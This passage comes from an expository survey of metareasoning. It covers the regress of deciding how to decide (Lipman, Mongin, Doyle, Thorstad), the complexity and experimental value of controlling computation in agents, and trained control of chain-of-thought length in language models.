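| D₀ | Sums of money | Save $5,000 |
| D₁ | Methods of choosing a sum | Spend an evening with a spreadsheet |
| D₂ | Ways of choosing a method | Ask a colleague which method worked for her |
| D₃ | Ways of deciding how to choose a method | Consider whether a colleague or a book would be the better guide |

We move from D₀ to D₁ because the saver's choice comes from a process that takes time and effort and that she can partly control. The same reason supports every later move, so there is no obvious place to stop.

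The regress raises three different worries. The first is that an agent that always had to decide how to decide would never act. The second is that a theorist seems unable to finish describing the agent's options, because every description leaves out the decisions one level up. The third is about justification. Everyone stops deliberating somewhere, but any reason for stopping there seems to need a further reason. A reply can answer one worry without answering the others. For example, a machine that flips a coin for every choice never gets stuck, but flipping a coin doesn't justify its choices.

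### Why agents don't get stuck

If every decision had to follow an earlier decision about how to make it, no agent could act, however fast it was. Suppose choosing a sum takes an hour, choosing the method takes half an hour, choosing how to choose the method takes a quarter of an hour, and so on. The total is only two hours, but the agent has no first step, because the higher decisions have to come first and there is no highest one.

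Agents can start and stop reasoning without deciding to. The saver may stop comparing pension plans because she is bored or the phone rings. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter makes no decisions about its own computation.

Doyle observes that most systems that reason about their own reasoning rely on well-chosen defaults at the first or second level. He explains that they lose little by this because each higher level can draw on less new information than the one before. The saver may know a lot about pensions and something about spreadsheets, but she probably knows almost nothing about how to choose a guide to methods, so she has little to think about at that level.

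A fixed program or a default therefore removes the worry that the agent would never act, but the program may still be a bad one. If a designer chose it, we can ask how the designer decided how long to spend on the choice. If natural selection or childhood experience produced it, the chain of decisions ends there because nobody chose it, though both can also produce bad habits.

Thorstad discusses a related reply by the social theorist Jon Elster, who proposed in 1983 that the agent should at some level stop deliberating and use satisficing to act. Thorstad objects that acting without further deliberation doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result. The saver could also deliberate about how to satisfice, since she needs an aspiration level, an order in which to look at plans and a rule for adjusting the level. Satisficing therefore doesn't by itself justify stopping, but a satisficer needn't get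 stuck, since the saver can take last year's figure as her aspiration level and begin.

### Lipman's growing list of options

Economists often explain imperfect choices by assuming that people use the best decision procedure, given the time and effort that deciding takes. In a 1991 paper, Lipman points out that this looks inconsistent. If people choose actions imperfectly because it is hard to do better, why would they choose procedures perfectly? The same question arises about procedures for choosing procedures.

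He assumes that agents choose whatever they perceive to be best. Their perceptions may be badly wrong, but he thinks that only whim could lead someone to choose one option while perceiving another as better. The theorist can then treat all of an agent's limits as limits on its perceptions. The remaining task is to describe those perceptions completely, including how the agent sees every way of improving them.

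In the choice between $100 for certain and a bet that pays $200 unless a particular 500-digit number is prime, the theorist builds up the description like this:

1. List the two options. The agent doesn't know whether the number is prime, so include a possible state for each answer.
2. Add ways of finding out, such as testing the number on a computer before choosing. The agent can still take either of the original options without thinking.
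3. The agent may not know how long the test would take, or whether its calculator can handle the number. Add states for these uncertainties.
4. Add ways of resolving the new uncertainties, such as buying a book of algorithms or learning a programming language. The agent may be uncertain about these too, so add more states, then more options, and so on.

Adding options must not change how the agent sees the earlier ones, because only the theorist's description is growing. If taking the bet without thinking seemed worth $150 at the start, it must still seem worth $150 later.

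The description is complete if another round would add nothing. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, and Lipman writes the condition as

O = D(U(O))

where O is the set of options, U(O) is the agent's uncertainty about them, and D gives the options the agent has in view of that uncertainty, including every way to resolve it. Such a set is easy to find for an ideal agent, which has no uncertainty of this kind, and for an agent that cannot compute, which has no way to reduce its uncertainty. Lipman proved that one also exists for agents that are uncertain and can do something about it.

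The proof requires a limit on what one computation can reveal. Suppose a single computation could answer any yes-or-no question about which state is the true one. With 10 states, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such questions. The agent could choose to ask any of them and may be uncertain about all these options, so the theorist has to add states to represent that uncertainty. But adding states creates more questions, which always outnumber the states, even when both are infinite. Lipman therefore limits how many aspects of its uncertainty an agent can learn about in one computation. This limit can be infinite, so it excludes very little.

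### Why countably many levels may not be enough

Lipman shows that, in general, a countable sequence of rounds (one whose members can be labelled 1, 2, 3 and so on without end) isn't enough to complete the theorist's description.

After all these rounds, the list contains every option that appeared in some numbered round. But the agent could also follow a procedure that investigates the uncertainty introduced in round 1, then the uncertainty from round 2, and so on without end. No numbered round contains this procedure, because it always uses computations that appear only in later rounds. Since the agent could follow it, it belongs in the description.

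Even a procedure that never performs more than two computations can be missing from every numbered round. Suppose the agent runs a computation whose result could be any whole number, and when the result is n, it investigates the uncertainty from round n. No numbered round contains this procedure, because n has no upper limit.

The theorist can add these procedures in a further round and continue from there. Mathematicians label the stage after all the whole numbers ω, and the following ones ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. A sequence that continues past the whole numbers in this way is called transfinite. Lipman proved that a long enough transfinite sequence always reaches a fixed point, where another round adds nothing. A procedure may have infinitely many possible courses, but there is a limit on how many, so there is also a limit on how many rounds it can draw on. If the sequence is long enough,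 all the rounds that a procedure draws on come before some later round in the sequence. Every procedure available to the agent has therefore already appeared by the end of the sequence.

Real reasoners probably don't need the longer sequence. Lipman shows that countably many rounds are enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many aspects of the agent's uncertainty, and if the number of computations in a procedure has an upper limit. Someone with a deadline who needs some minimum time for each computation meets the last condition, and any physical computer presumably meets the other two. Lipman avoided relying on these conditions because many problems have no obvious deadline, and there usually seems to be time for one more computation.

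### What the fixed point does and doesn't prove

The theorem shows that a theorist can consistently describe an agent as limited while assuming that it chooses the procedure it perceives to be best. The description can include all of the agent's uncertainty about procedures, so the assumption doesn't make the agent an ideal reasoner. Lipman emphasises that the theorist, not the agent, works through the sequence. His result therefore addresses the theorist's worry, but he doesn't offer it as an account of how anyone decides.

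The proof shows that a complete description exists but gives no method for writing one. Lipman says that his model covers only how an agent gets from its perception of a problem to a choice, and that a complete theory would also explain how the facts of the problem lead to that perception. The perception may depend on trivial details of presentation. Suppose someone has a list of 45,000 options, and the second option is better than the first whatever happens. They will probably notice this and reject the first. If the better option were 20,000th on the list, they might easily overlook it and choose the worse one.

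The theorem also does not guarantee that the complete list has a best option. There would be none if the list contained an endless series of ever better procedures, as with programs for a computer with unlimited memory. Lipman notes that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure itself. An agent that insisted on being certain about its method before using it could therefore never begin.

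Thorstad doubts that these enormous problems have much to do with the ones limited agents face. The effort needed to solve each problem grows rapidly at higher levels of the regress, while the benefit soon shrinks. This is a strong objection to the view that the saver ought to solve the problem at the fixed point. It is a weaker objection to Lipman's own claim, which is only that the theorist's assumptions are consistent.

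### Less reassuring results

The economists Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser analysed the regress in 1988. Lipman, who discovered their work after finishing his paper, says their approach and conclusions are quite different from his. Mongin returned to the subject in 2000 and, according to Thorstad, examined a kind of solution in which the theorist asks whether moving to higher levels eventually stops affecting what the agent does. If every rational choice from D₃ upwards leads the saver to put aside $5,000, she can do that and ignore the higher levels.

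According to Thorstad, Mongin found that a solution exists only if the agent's deliberation leads to the same act in every state of the world. This excludes most useful deliberation. For example, the saver might sensibly find out whether her employer adds to her contributions, then save $5,000 if it does and $2,000 if it doesn't. This method fails Mongin's condition because it leads to different acts in different states. To meet the condition, she would have to save the same amount, such as $5,000, whatever she found out.

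Lipman's and Mongin's results are compatible because they concern different questions. Lipman proved that the list of options can be complete. Mongin also required rational decisions at different levels to fit together, and found that they rarely do. His result is therefore a problem mainly for people who think that a rational decision at each level must be justified by the level above.

### Whether stopping can be justified

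Thorstad cites the philosophers Holly Smith (1991) and Hanti Lin (2014) on what the regress problem is. The hardest version of the problem is to explain why it is rational for an agent to stop at one level when it could have gone up another.

A similar problem arises for beliefs. If beliefs need support from other beliefs, then either the chain of support never ends, it ends in beliefs that need no further support, or the beliefs support one another. Replies to the regress of decisions tend to take one of the last two forms.

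Doyle's answer relies on decisions at different levels supporting one another. He says an agent that stops deliberating at one level has in effect made the decisions for all the higher levels at once. When the saver opens her spreadsheet without further thought, she also settles how much to think about methods and how much to think about choosing between them. Doyle suggests that stopping is rational if the agent can judge it rational afterwards, using the expectations and preferences that result from making all these decisions together. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called such decisions ratified. Doyle compares them with John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person has exactly the beliefs and principles they think they should have.

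Suppose the saver stops after one evening. She now expects a second evening would improve her plan by $30, and she values an evening at $60. She was right to stop by her own estimates, so her decision is ratified. But if she had discovered during the first evening that she had overlooked a $500 contribution from her employer, she would judge that she should continue, and the decision to stop would fail the test.

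Ratification shows that a decision fits the agent's own views, but those views may be poor. An overconfident saver expects to gain nothing from further thought, so she will ratify a hasty decision. Two people with the same information could also stop at different points and each ratify their own decision. The test works only as a standard, because an agent that had to apply it before every decision would be adding another level of reasoning. Doyle avoids this problem by requiring only that someone could judge the stopping point rational, whether or not anyone does.

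Thorstad instead allows the chain to end. Because he judges acts, deliberation and the control of deliberation separately, he thinks the saver faces several decision problems and doesn't need a single solution for all of them. She faces a problem at a given level only if she has options there as a rational agent. On many views she has such options only at the first few levels, though Thorstad's approach doesn't rule out infinitely many. If she does face a higher-level problem, the best response may be to do nothing, since twelfth-order deliberation, for example, would probably be too unreliable to be worth the effort. He adds that people may control their deliberation largely by responding to feelings that arise while they think, such as a sense that an answer is wrong, without forming beliefs about their own methods.

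On this account, stopping is rational if no alternative has higher expected utility, even if the saver hasn't worked that out. This answers the worry about justification, because there can be a good reason to stop without anyone having shown that there is.

The saver can sometimes decide whether to stop now from a single estimate. Suppose the best possible choice would be worth at most $25 more to her than the one she would make now, and any further thought, at any level, would take time worth at least $30. Even thinking at a higher level can benefit her only by improving her final choice, so no further thought could be worthwhile, and she can stop without considering each level separately.

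This works only when little is at stake. If the best choice might be worth $5,000 more, the same reasoning doesn't rule out another evening's work, and she needs a rougher judgment about how much that evening would help. In either case she relies on an estimate she could have examined further. If justification requires her to examine every estimate, the regress is real and she can't meet the requirement. But then she can't justify any other belief or decision either, so the regress is not a special objection to controlling one's reasoning.

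### Limiting how far deliberation can move a choice

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, argue that metareasoning only moves the difficulty to another problem. An agent that finds it too hard to pick the policy with the highest utility, U, might try to maximise U − C, where C is the cost of evaluating the policy. Suppose three policies have utilities of 5, 7 and 9 and costs of 1, 2 and 6. The net values are 4, 5 and 3, so the second policy is best. But to find this out, the agent must solve another maximisation problem, with U′ = U − C in place of U. Solving that problem also has a cost, C′, and subtracting it creates a third problem. They add that each higher-level problem is typically harder than the one below it.

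They conclude that an agent cannot fully take account of its own resources for deliberation. They accept that metareasoning can be useful, but deny that it can formally define limited rationality. This is a good criticism of any theory that requires the agent to solve the higher problem exactly, but it has less force against rough control. For example, a program with records showing that its answers rarely improve after three minutes can stop then without comparing every policy.

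In their alternative, the agent just tries to maximise U until it unexpectedly runs out of resources. To an observer, its choice looks like a deliberate trade-off between utility and the cost of deliberation, but the agent never made that trade-off. Ortega and colleagues measure the cost by treating deliberation as a random search. The agent begins with a prior policy Q, which gives the probability of its choosing each option without deliberating, and ends with a policy P. Moving further from Q takes more search. The policy it reaches is the one that maximises

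F(P) = Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)]

where both sums run over the options x. The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far P has moved from Q, and is zero if they are the same. The number α sets how far deliberation can take the agent. If α is close to zero, the agent keeps its prior policy, and if α is very large, it nearly always takes the best option. The solution is

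P(x) = Q(x) e^(αU(x)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that without deliberating, the saver would have a 0.8 chance of leaving her money in the bank and a 0.2 chance of putting it into a pension. The pension is worth 1 to her and the bank account 0. With natural logarithms, the formula gives the following results.

| α | Chance of choosing the pension | Expected utility minus information cost | Average number of options considered |
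|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 4.9 |

When α is 1, switching to the pension for certain would have an expected utility of 1 and an information cost of log 5, or about 1.61, for a net value of −0.61. Keeping her prior policy would have a net value of 0.20. Her best option is to move partway toward the pension, for a net value of 0.30.

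The saver doesn't have to calculate this, because a simple search produces the same probabilities. Each option comes to mind with the probability her prior policy gives it, and she accepts it with probability e^(α(U − U\*)), where U\* is the highest utility available. If she rejects it, she waits for another, which may be the same one again. When α is 1, she accepts the pension every time she thinks of it and the bank account 37 per cent of the times she thinks of it. If she doesn't know the highest utility, she can use an overestimate. Setting U\* at 2 doesn't change her probability of ending up with each option, but it raises the average number of options she considers from 2 to 5.5.

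The length of the search depends on α and on the proportion of good options, but not on the total number of options. In a simulation with a million policies, Ortega and colleagues found that longer searches led to better choices, but with diminishing returns.

An agent that searches this way doesn't get stuck, because it makes no decisions about how to search and will sooner or later accept an option. The theorist also needs only one level of description, because α stands for all of the agent's limits. But this works only while α is fixed from outside. Ortega and colleagues see an advantage in letting an agent choose α to make its search easier or harder, but the agent then has to decide how to choose it. The formula doesn't justify one value of α over another, or one prior policy over another. The choice of prior policy, Q, matters a great deal, because any option with zero probability under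 Q also has zero probability under P, however large α is.

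## Whether controlling reasoning repays its cost in machines

Even if an agent escapes the regress, controlling its reasoning can take more effort than it saves, as happened when Soar's learned rules took longer to test than the search they replaced. Theorists have studied how hard it is to choose computations optimally, and experimenters have compared machines that control their own reasoning with machines that follow a fixed routine.

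### How hard it is to choose computations well

*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) studies three problems that most systems for controlling reasoning have to solve in some form.

| Problem | Example | How hard it is |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing time among several tasks | Planning newspaper deliveries in three cities | NP-complete, even if the agent can predict exactly what each hour will achieve |
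| Choosing which options to evaluate | Testing three sites for metal before digging at one | NP-hard, even with one simple test per option |
| Choosing tests to identify the state of the world | Finding out whether a gap is a staircase, a hole or a canyon | PSPACE-hard, or NP-hard if each state allows only one answer to each test |

An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

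In the first example, the newspaper company has a workable plan for each city and five hours in which an anytime algorithm can improve the plans. The best division is three hours on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5. With six hours, the company should spend them all on the third city and save 4, so one more hour changes the division completely. This couldn't happen if each hour spent on a city saved less than the one before, because the company could then give each hour in turn to the city where it would save most. But many algorithms achieve nothing while they set up, and some stall and then improve again when they switch to another kind of search.

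The difficulty matters less in a case this small. If the company counts time in whole minutes, it can add one city at a time and try every split, which takes about 45,000 comparisons per city.

In the second example, a robot can dig at one of three sites. Gold is worth 5, silver 3, copper 2 and an empty hole 0, and not digging is worth 1. The gold site contains gold with probability 1/8, and the silver and copper sites each contain their metal with probability 1/2. The silver test takes three units of time and the copper test takes two. Both are always right. The gold test takes two units and is right 14 times in 15. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't.

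This plan yields 2.28 on average, while digging for silver without any test yields 1.5. If the robot continues sensibly, starting with copper instead yields 2.25 and starting with gold yields 2.23. So nearly all of the benefit comes from testing at all, and finding the best order adds little. A proof that finding the best plan in every case is NP-hard doesn't show that a rough plan loses much.

A rough plan loses more in the third example. A robot facing a gap gains 2 by descending it if it is a staircase and 1 by jumping it if it is a hole. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it must walk away unless it is certain. It has time for two tests. Checking whether it is inside a building may show that the gap is a staircase. Dropping an object and listening narrows the possibilities but can never identify the gap by itself. The best plan is to drop the object first and choose the second test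 by the result, for an expected gain of 5/12. A robot following the one-step rule would start with the building test and expect to gain only 1/3, a fifth less.

Conitzer and Sandholm say their results aren't an argument against controlling reasoning. They recommend looking for methods that are fast in special cases, usually fast, or always fast but only approximately optimal.

### Deciding between thinking and acting

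*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) reports a result that looks more encouraging. Lin and colleagues considered an agent that plans while events continue around it, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each moment, the rover either takes the action its current plan recommends or uses the moment to improve the plan. They proved that if running the planner to the end takes N steps, the work of finding the best mixture of thinking and acting grows no faster than some fixed power of N.

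This is compatible with the earlier results because Conitzer and Sandholm measured difficulty against the size of the problem's description, while Lin and colleagues measured it against the planner's running time, which may already be enormous. The rover in Lin and colleagues' study also decides only whether to think, not what to think about.

Even a polynomial increase can be too large to be practical. The proof treats each combination of the agent's situation and the planner's internal state as a separate case. For a rover with 10,000 possible positions and a planner that runs for a million steps, there are ten billion cases.

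Lin and colleagues themselves call optimal control impractical. Computing it takes longer than solving the original problem, so the agent would have to divide its time between planning and controlling the planning. Choosing that division is another control problem, which restarts the regress. Setting up the control problem may also require running the planner to the end, which would leave no planning to control. The agent would also have to know in advance how each planning step will change the plan.

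They therefore designed an approximation. Their planner keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of each action and lowers these limits as it runs. They based the controller on the assumptions that the next cycle of thinking will be the last and that this cycle will lower each limit by no more than the previous one did.

Suppose the limit for action A is 20 and fell by 6 last time, while the limit for B is 18 and fell by 1. In one version of the method, the controller assumes that both will now fall by the same fraction of those amounts, with every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the fraction is above 0.4, A becomes the better choice. Averaged over all fractions, being able to switch to A lowers the expected cost by 0.9, so the agent should think for another cycle if doing so costs less than that.

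Lin and colleagues tested this on a windy 100-by-100 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal in one corner. The table shows the expected cost of reaching the goal with the agent's crude starting plan and with the best possible plan, ignoring the computation needed to find that plan.

| Test world | Starting plan | Best plan | Result of approximate control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, with different costs of thinking | 1,089 | 104 | Better than every fixed routine |
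| Wind, with different costs of moving | 767 | 68 | Better than every fixed routine |
| Thinking and moving are very costly at the start | 979 | 114 | Large improvement |
| Wind blows the agent off course while it thinks | 251 | 66 | Little improvement |
| The same, with an extra wind that helps it recover | 119 | 66 | Much better than in the previous world |

The fixed routines either thought for a set number of cycles before moving or stopped to think at random with a set probability. In the first two worlds, approximate control beat the best-tuned of these routines and needed no tuning itself. In the third, it learned to leave the starting cell, where thinking carried a high penalty, and think elsewhere, which a routine that thinks only at the start cannot do.

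In the fourth world, thinking for one to three cycles and then acting was close to optimal. The controller did well in many runs, but sometimes it thought for too long and the wind carried it somewhere it could hardly return from. A better plan offered less benefit than in the first three worlds, and a wrong decision to think was much harder to undo.

When the researchers made the control more careful by having the controller look several cycles ahead, it performed poorly because errors in its predictions accumulated. Looking further ahead is better in principle, as the example of the robot and the gap shows, but it helps only if the agent can predict the results of its thinking well enough.

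### How often to reconsider a plan

An agent carrying out a plan has to decide when to stop and reconsider it. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, presented a simulated world for studying such decisions. A robot carries tiles to holes on a grid while tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear at a rate the researcher sets. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy for controlling reasoning to depend largely on the environment.

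Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare strategies in several kinds of environment. A "bold" agent finishes its plan before reconsidering it, while a "cautious" one reconsiders at every opportunity. The experiments showed that committing to a plan can be effective.

The computer scientist Martha Pollack repeated and extended these experiments in a richer Tileworld, where the robot also had to manage its fuel and earned more points for matching a tile's shape to the hole. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, she compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change. She ran each combination 51 times, for a total of 7,854 runs of 80,000 simulated clock ticks each.

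The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one, however fast the world changed. The difference was modest, and it was statistically significant except in the slowest and fastest worlds. As the world changed faster, the advantage of commitment grew and then shrank. Beyond a certain point, further commitment made no difference.

Pollack explains the rise and fall with two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear and the robot usually has time to consider them all, so ignoring them saves little. As the world speeds up, more options appear and the robot has less time to consider them, so commitment becomes more useful. But the robot also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more. In the fastest world, both agents failed at almost all their tasks.

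These results don't show that an agent should ignore everything until its plan is finished. Pollack's strategy, called filtering, screens out new options that conflict with the current plan unless they look important enough. The screening is itself a form of control, and it takes little computation because it lets the agent deliberate fully about only a few options.

A calculation suggests why a fixed routine can do well here. Suppose checking the plan takes time worth 2 points, and following an outdated plan loses 1 point per tick. If the plan becomes outdated about once in 100 ticks, the agent should check it every 20 ticks, losing about 0.1 points per tick to checking and 0.1 to outdated plans. If the plan becomes outdated four times as often, the best interval is 10 ticks, with a total loss of about 0.4 points per tick. An agent that kept checking every 20 ticks would lose about 0.5,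 only a quarter more. A large misjudgment of how often the plan becomes outdated is more serious. If it happened only once in 10,000 ticks, checking every 20 would lose about five times as much as checking every 200.

An agent that will face very different rates of change therefore has more reason to adjust its routine as it goes. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), gave a Tileworld agent a way to do this, based on Russell and Wefald's work. Before each action, the agent compares the expected value of the next step in its plan with that of the step it would take after deliberating, minus the value lost by delaying. It deliberates only if the latter is higher. Schut and Wooldridge report that this agent outperformed agents with fixed policies. But they gave it the probabilities of changes in its environment and kept them constant, and an agent that had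 to learn them would have a harder task.

### Learning which computations to run

An agent can avoid much of the work of controlling its reasoning by learning a policy in advance. Callaway and colleagues did this with their program, which they trained to value computations by a weighted mixture of simpler quantities. They also tested it on two tasks harder than the prediction task described earlier.

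In one task, the program chose among two to five options with unknown success rates and could first run up to 24 simulations. In the other, it planned a path through a branching tree whose nodes were each worth 1 or −1, and it could reveal any node's value in exchange for a deduction from its result. The table gives the average result after deductions for thinking.

| Method | Choosing an option | Planning a path, per step |
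|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0.660 | Too slow to compute for large trees |
| Hay and colleagues' blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368, in an adapted version |
| Learned policy | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Choosing at once, without thinking | 0.50 | 0 |
| Thinking as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

Callaway and colleagues report that the learned policy reached 99.1 per cent of the best possible result in the first task. This percentage overstates the benefit of thinking, because a program that never thinks already scores 0.50. Thinking could add at most 0.16 to that score, and the learned policy gained about 96 per cent of this amount, compared with about 63 per cent for the one-step rule. In the path-planning task, the learned policy reached 98.4 per cent of the best possible result on the two smallest sizes of tree, for which the researchers could compute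 the best policy. In both tasks, thinking as much as possible was worse than not thinking.

These figures leave out the work of controlling the reasoning, which Callaway and colleagues included in their tornado example. An official has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado badly damages, so she should evacuate a city if its chance of such damage is above 5 per cent. Each city's chance starts at 10 per cent.

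One reassuring simulation lowers this chance to exactly 5 per cent, which makes evacuating and staying equally good, so the one-step rule assigns no value to a single simulation. A second reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 3.3 per cent, and staying is then better than evacuating by a third of a point. The probability that both simulations are reassuring is about 0.86, so planning for two simulations is worth about 0.29 points per city.

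The learned policy takes one to three milliseconds to choose the next simulation, which then takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours to run. To be cautious, Callaway and colleagues allowed 3.6 seconds for each choice, and even then, choosing took no more time over the whole day than one simulation. The policy led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly, however long each simulation took. It helped most when there were 30 cities and when the simulations were neither very short nor very long.

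The scenario is hypothetical, and the comparison leaves out the time spent training the policy beforehand. Callaway and colleagues suggest using the method when the same kind of problem comes up many times and each computation takes much longer to run than to choose. They acknowledge that the time needed to compute one of the quantities in their mixture exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

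### Reasoning length in language models

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Each token takes computing time, so a longer chain of thought takes more.

An early attempt to train models on the value of computation came from De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*. They gave each chain of thought the reward

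reward = log P(answer | question, reasoning) − log P(answer | question) − γ × length

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, length is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and γ is the price of a token. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning helps, and the third what it costs.

Suppose γ is 0.005, logarithms are natural, and a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without reasoning. A 100-token chain that raises this to 0.8 gives a net gain of 1.39 − 0.5 = 0.89. A 250-token chain that raises it to 0.9 gives a net gain of only 1.50 − 1.25 = 0.25. On an easy question, where the probability is 0.9 without reasoning, a 40-token chain that raises it to 0.95 gives a net gain of 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15, so the model should answer without reasoning.

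De Sabbata and colleagues had a model generate four reasoning chains for each practice question. They kept the chains with an above-average reward for that question, trained the model on them and repeated the process five times. The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared their method mainly with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on chains of any length that lead to correct answers.

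| Model and method | Accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted with worked examples | 34.8% | 262 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on value of computation | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted with worked examples | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on value of computation | 63.5% | 146 |

The new method used 23 per cent fewer tokens than STaR with the smaller model and 32 per cent fewer with the larger one, but its gains in accuracy were within the margin of error.

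De Sabbata and colleagues checked whether the models were saving tokens simply by reasoning less about everything. They called a question easy if the model had answered it correctly without reasoning, and hard if it hadn't. The smaller model used 72 tokens on easy questions and 145 on hard ones. That is 50 per cent fewer on easy questions, compared with 34 per cent fewer under STaR, so the model had become better at matching its reasoning to the question. The larger model used 36 per cent fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones under either method, so it had learned to reason more briefly but no more selectively.

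The comparison also suggests that a model has some information about a question's difficulty before it answers, but that ordinary training can leave this information unused. Even without special training, the base models wrote 19 to 24 per cent less on questions they could answer directly than on the others. The versions their developer had trained to follow instructions wrote almost the same amount on both kinds (221 and 222 tokens for the smaller one).

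On a broader test with unfamiliar questions, the new method used 36 per cent fewer tokens than STaR with the smaller model and 28 per cent fewer with the larger. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 27.0 to 29.5 per cent, and the larger model's fell from 40.2 to 36.4 per cent. Both changes are within the margin of error, but if the larger model's loss is real, it could outweigh the tokens saved.

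Training also takes computation. Five rounds on a growing set of questions required about 57,000 chains, or more than 11 million tokens at 200 tokens each. The larger model saved about 107 tokens per question compared with prompting, so it would have to answer roughly 100,000 questions to offset generating the chains, and more to offset the rest of the training. A popular service could reach that number quickly, but someone with a few hundred questions could not.

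### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

The maximising view implies that if thinking took no time or computation, more of it would never make a choice worse on average, since the agent could ignore the result. A language model cannot easily ignore its own reasoning, because the text it has written influences everything it writes next. Extra reasoning can therefore lower accuracy, even leaving aside the time and computation it uses.

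*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) examines when longer reasoning makes models less accurate. On standard arithmetic tests, models stayed accurate as their reasoning grew longer. The researchers therefore built five main tasks to look for conditions that cause the problem, and they found some. Longer reasoning did little damage on problems where larger models had done worse than smaller ones, so the two kinds of failure seem to have different causes. Because the researchers designed the tasks to expose the problem, their results show that it exists but not how common it is in ordinary use.

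Training can change how the length of a model's reasoning affects its accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an untrained model's accuracy on questions about sound collapsed as its reasoning grew longer. With standard training on correct answers, accuracy was erratic and longer reasoning had no clear benefit. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5 per cent. Adding a penalty for overthinking helped mainly by shortening the reasoning. Accuracy then peaked at 77.1 per cent with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

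### Who controls the amount of thinking

De Sabbata and colleagues train a model to adjust the length of its own reasoning. They contrast this with systems in which the user sets a limit, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and with routers, which send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model.

A user who sets how much a model reasons may know how urgent or important the answer is, which the model may be unable to find out. But one setting for many questions gives easy and hard ones the same allowance, unless the model also adjusts its reasoning within that allowance. A higher setting may not help, since longer reasoning can lower accuracy. A router, which chooses a model for each question, can treat questions differently, but it usually has to estimate the difficulty before any reasoning has begun, and someone has to maintain several models. A model that controls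 its own reasoning can respond to what it finds along the way, but it has to be trained to do so.

Controlling reasoning is worthwhile only if the benefit of dividing effort better outweighs the effort spent on control. Suppose a short answer is right on 95 per cent of easy questions and 40 per cent of hard ones, while long reasoning is right on 95 per cent of easy questions and 80 per cent of hard ones. A right answer earns 1 point, but the effort involved takes away 0.015 points for a short answer and 0.15 for long reasoning. A quick check of whether a question is easy or hard is right 80 per cent of the time and takes away 0.005 points, while a careful check is right 95 per cent of the time and takes away 0.05.

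| Method | Half easy, half hard | Nine in ten easy | Nine in ten hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer briefly | 0.660 | 0.880 | 0.440 |
| Always reason at length | 0.725 | 0.785 | 0.665 |
| Quick check, then choose | 0.748 | 0.872 | 0.623 |
| Careful check, then choose | 0.733 | 0.849 | 0.616 |

The quick check is best when the questions are evenly mixed. If nearly all are of one kind, a fixed routine is better, because even a check that is wrong only 20 per cent of the time spoils more answers than it improves. This is similar to Lin and colleagues' fourth world, where thinking briefly and then acting was nearly always right.

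In the mixed case, the careful check divides the questions better than the quick one, which adds 0.03, but running it subtracts 0.045 more than running the quick check. The careful check would be the best method if running it subtracted less than 0.035 in total. In the tornado example, the choice takes milliseconds and the simulations it controls take hours, so even elaborate control would take almost no time by comparison. A language model that can answer an easy question in 50 tokens has much less room for control, since a check that used another 50 would double the work.

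## Whether people allocate their thinking as the theory says

A researcher who trains a language model can decide what a token costs, but nobody can look up what a minute of thought costs a person. Psychologists who want to know whether people divide their thinking well have to make an assumption about that cost, work out the best way to think given the assumption, and compare it with what people do. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this into a method with five steps:

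1. Describe the problem that some mental ability solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Assume which mental operations people can use to approximate the solution, what the operations cost, and how much a better answer is worth.
3. Find the way of combining the operations that best balances accuracy against cost.
4. Compare its predictions with people's behaviour.
5. Where the predictions fail, revise the assumptions and start again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

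The third step looks for the heuristic

h\* = argmax [E(u(result)) − E(cost(t, ρ, λ))], taken over all h in H

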